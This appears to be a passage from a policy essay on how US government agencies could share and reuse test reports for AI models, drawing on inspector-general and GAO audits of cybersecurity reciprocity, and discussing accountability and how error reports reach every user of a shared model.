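Reuse of assessments is further along for computer systems than for AI models. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026) describes a shared repository of cybersecurity authorisations and new policies on reciprocity with the Department of War. It credits the repository with ending duplicate assessments of hardware and software, but gives no figures for the work saved. Standards for adopting AI were still in development. An exchange could do the same for AI by storing each model's test reports with its catalogue entry.

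The NSA also has a role in testing commercial models under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations such as hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

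These tests serve a different purpose from accreditation. A high score means that a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the FBI cannot use it to judge how well the model translates. In August 2026 Defense One reported that the White House had excluded models with openly published weights from the scheme, even though these are the easiest for agencies to exchange. It was not yet clear whether the voluntary programme was fully operational.

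### What auditors have found

Agencies have had rules on reciprocity for years. The most detailed public figures on how well agencies follow them are in the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* (2021), which found that two of the four organisations it examined did not use reciprocity properly.

One of those two, the Defense Logistics Agency, had unticked the box that offered its systems' documents to the rest of the department. Its officials thought their systems had unique missions and were relevant only to their own staff. They also had not appointed anyone to look for assessments they could reuse. In all, the auditors identified seven organisations that had kept authorised systems out of the sharing scheme.

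The department's chief information officer had demanded more sharing since 2016 but did not check whether it happened. Both organisations corrected their mistakes during the audit, so the cause was apparently inattention more than technical obstacles. But in May 2024, in the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), the deputy secretary of defence was still calling for a "culture of collaboration" on testing.

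The Air Force did better. Its own auditors found that staff had reduced repeated testing by using five shared packages of security controls. But the Pentagon's scheme let organisations withhold documents for classified systems, and an exchange with the same exemption would lose most of the test reports it needs.

Agencies can also trust each other's approvals too readily. In a later audit of five systems, DoD OIG found that all used properly authorised commercial cloud services, but that the responsible officials had not reviewed all the required documents. In February 2026 DoD OIG still listed one recommendation as open, which was for the Air Force to reconsider the authorisations of two systems.

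That caution is justified. An evaluation in the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) found NGA's information security programme ineffective overall. It made 17 findings and 40 recommendations, one of which was that the managers of Maven fill gaps in their records of its equipment and software.

Reciprocity also depends on knowing which models exist. In December 2024 the same inspector general reported that NGA had no complete inventory of its AI, and warned that this could lead to duplicate work and too little sharing. NGA's annual report to ODNI on its AI projects was also incomplete. NGA satisfied the auditors on the inventory within four months, which suggests that such gaps are not hard to close once someone looks for them.

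Homeland Security has had similar trouble. GAO found in 2024 that one of the two cybersecurity entries in the department's AI inventory was not AI. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the department's inspector general named 20 areas for improvement. According to Biometric Update, the department documented 13 uses of AI at least a year late. The Department of Defense is exempt from the government-wide inventory requirement, as GAO notes, so outsiders cannot check its AI uses in the same way.

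These audits count missing documents and late entries. They do not measure how often an agency relied on a bad test, and most concern ordinary computer systems. Still, an exchange that lets agencies choose whether to supply catalogue entries and test reports will probably have many gaps in both.

### The argument for speed

Slow testing does harm. If the FBI spends six months testing a translation model, recordings go unheard in the meantime, and a better model may be out by the time it finishes. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that agencies buying this slowly are no longer buying innovation. Section 1521 of the defence act now sets mandatory timelines for Pentagon officials who authorise cloud services.

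Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven and its Joint AI Center, supports moving quickly but told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". He was discussing a 90-day deadline for revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. His warning also applies to exchanges, because a fault that one agency misses in its hurry will reach every agency that relies on its tests.

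GAO reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help local communities plan for natural disasters but could not award a new contract in time to meet its deadlines. The agency therefore used an existing contract, whose terms did not allow it to require the vendor to test the product after the purchase.

Much of the delay comes from repeating work and waiting for signatures, so agencies can save time there without testing less. They can also match the tests to the risk, as section 6603 requires. The FBI might let the translation model sort a backlog of recordings after a week of local tests, while linguists check a sample of the recordings it sets aside. The FBI should not use a translation to support an arrest until a linguist has listened to the call.

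### Who answers for a failure

Under ICD 503, the official who authorises a system is accountable to the head of the agency, who is ultimately responsible. The official must be a government employee and must write down the reasons for the decision, its conditions and its limits. If the FBI applied the same rule to models, its director would answer for the decision to use the translator, even if the FBI had relied on the NSA's tests. That is reasonable, because only the FBI knows what it will do with a translation.

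The NSA should be responsible for what it told the FBI about the model. If it knew that the translator confused two common verbs and left this out of the test report, it would be largely at fault for a resulting wrongful arrest. The FBI would be at fault if it used the translator on noisy recordings after the report warned against doing so. A host should also be responsible for changes it makes without notice.

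The agencies should agree on this division in writing before the transfer. In the Curveball case, the service that passed on the reports left the checking to analysts who had no means of doing it.

If agencies disagree about whether to accept an assessment, the intelligence community's chief information officer mediates. That officer can only make recommendations to the head of the agency concerned, so an agency that distrusts a model's tests can still refuse to accept them. A dispute with an office outside the intelligence community, such as an FBI criminal squad, would need a separate arrangement.

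Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that using AI lawfully will always require a human to "double-, triple-check". Human review doesn't settle who is responsible, and it works only if the reviewer can spot the error. An FBI agent who does not speak the dialect cannot notice that a translation has left out a "not". An analyst who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

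### Getting reports and corrections to every user

Agencies often fail to record what went wrong, even for their own use. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from their purchases, because their policies did not require it, and all four agreed to change those policies. An exchange should make reporting a condition of access from the start.

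The June 2026 executive order set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse could deal with a flaw in the program that loads the NSA's translation model, but it has no stated role when the model itself reverses the meaning of an idiom. An ordinary software patch can't fix that error, because correcting it means changing the weights.

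If an FBI linguist finds such an error, the linguist's report should give the model's fingerprint, the instructions and tools in use, the original words, and both the wrong and the right translation. The NSA then tries to reproduce the error to find out whether it comes from the model or from the FBI's settings.

Without waiting for the answer, the exchange should immediately warn every agency that the catalogue lists as using that version or a model derived from it. Each agency should confirm receipt. If the NSA issues a corrected version, recipients need to repeat their local tests, because retraining can fix one idiom and damage another. If the NSA cannot correct the fault, it may have to withdraw the model.

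The original call may belong to a compartment that most users cannot access. The NSA could send everyone a short warning, such as "do not rely on translations of conditional threats", and restrict the call to people with access. The warning also needs protection, because people under surveillance could learn from it how to confuse the translator.

The FBI also has to deal with translations it has already saved. If the error affects 0.2% of 40,000 translations, about 80 are wrong, and some may be in case files. Logs of which model version produced each translation would narrow the search. If one of the 80 supported a criminal charge, prosecutors might have to tell the defence.

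Agencies using a widely shared model will also send its supplier more requests than it can handle at once. In February 2026 the inspectors general of NGA and the Department of War reported good progress in bringing Maven into use, but found no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities. According to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), they recommended a documented process for submitting, ranking and addressing users' needs. The NSA would need a similar process for its translator, or it may fix faults first for whichever agency complains most.
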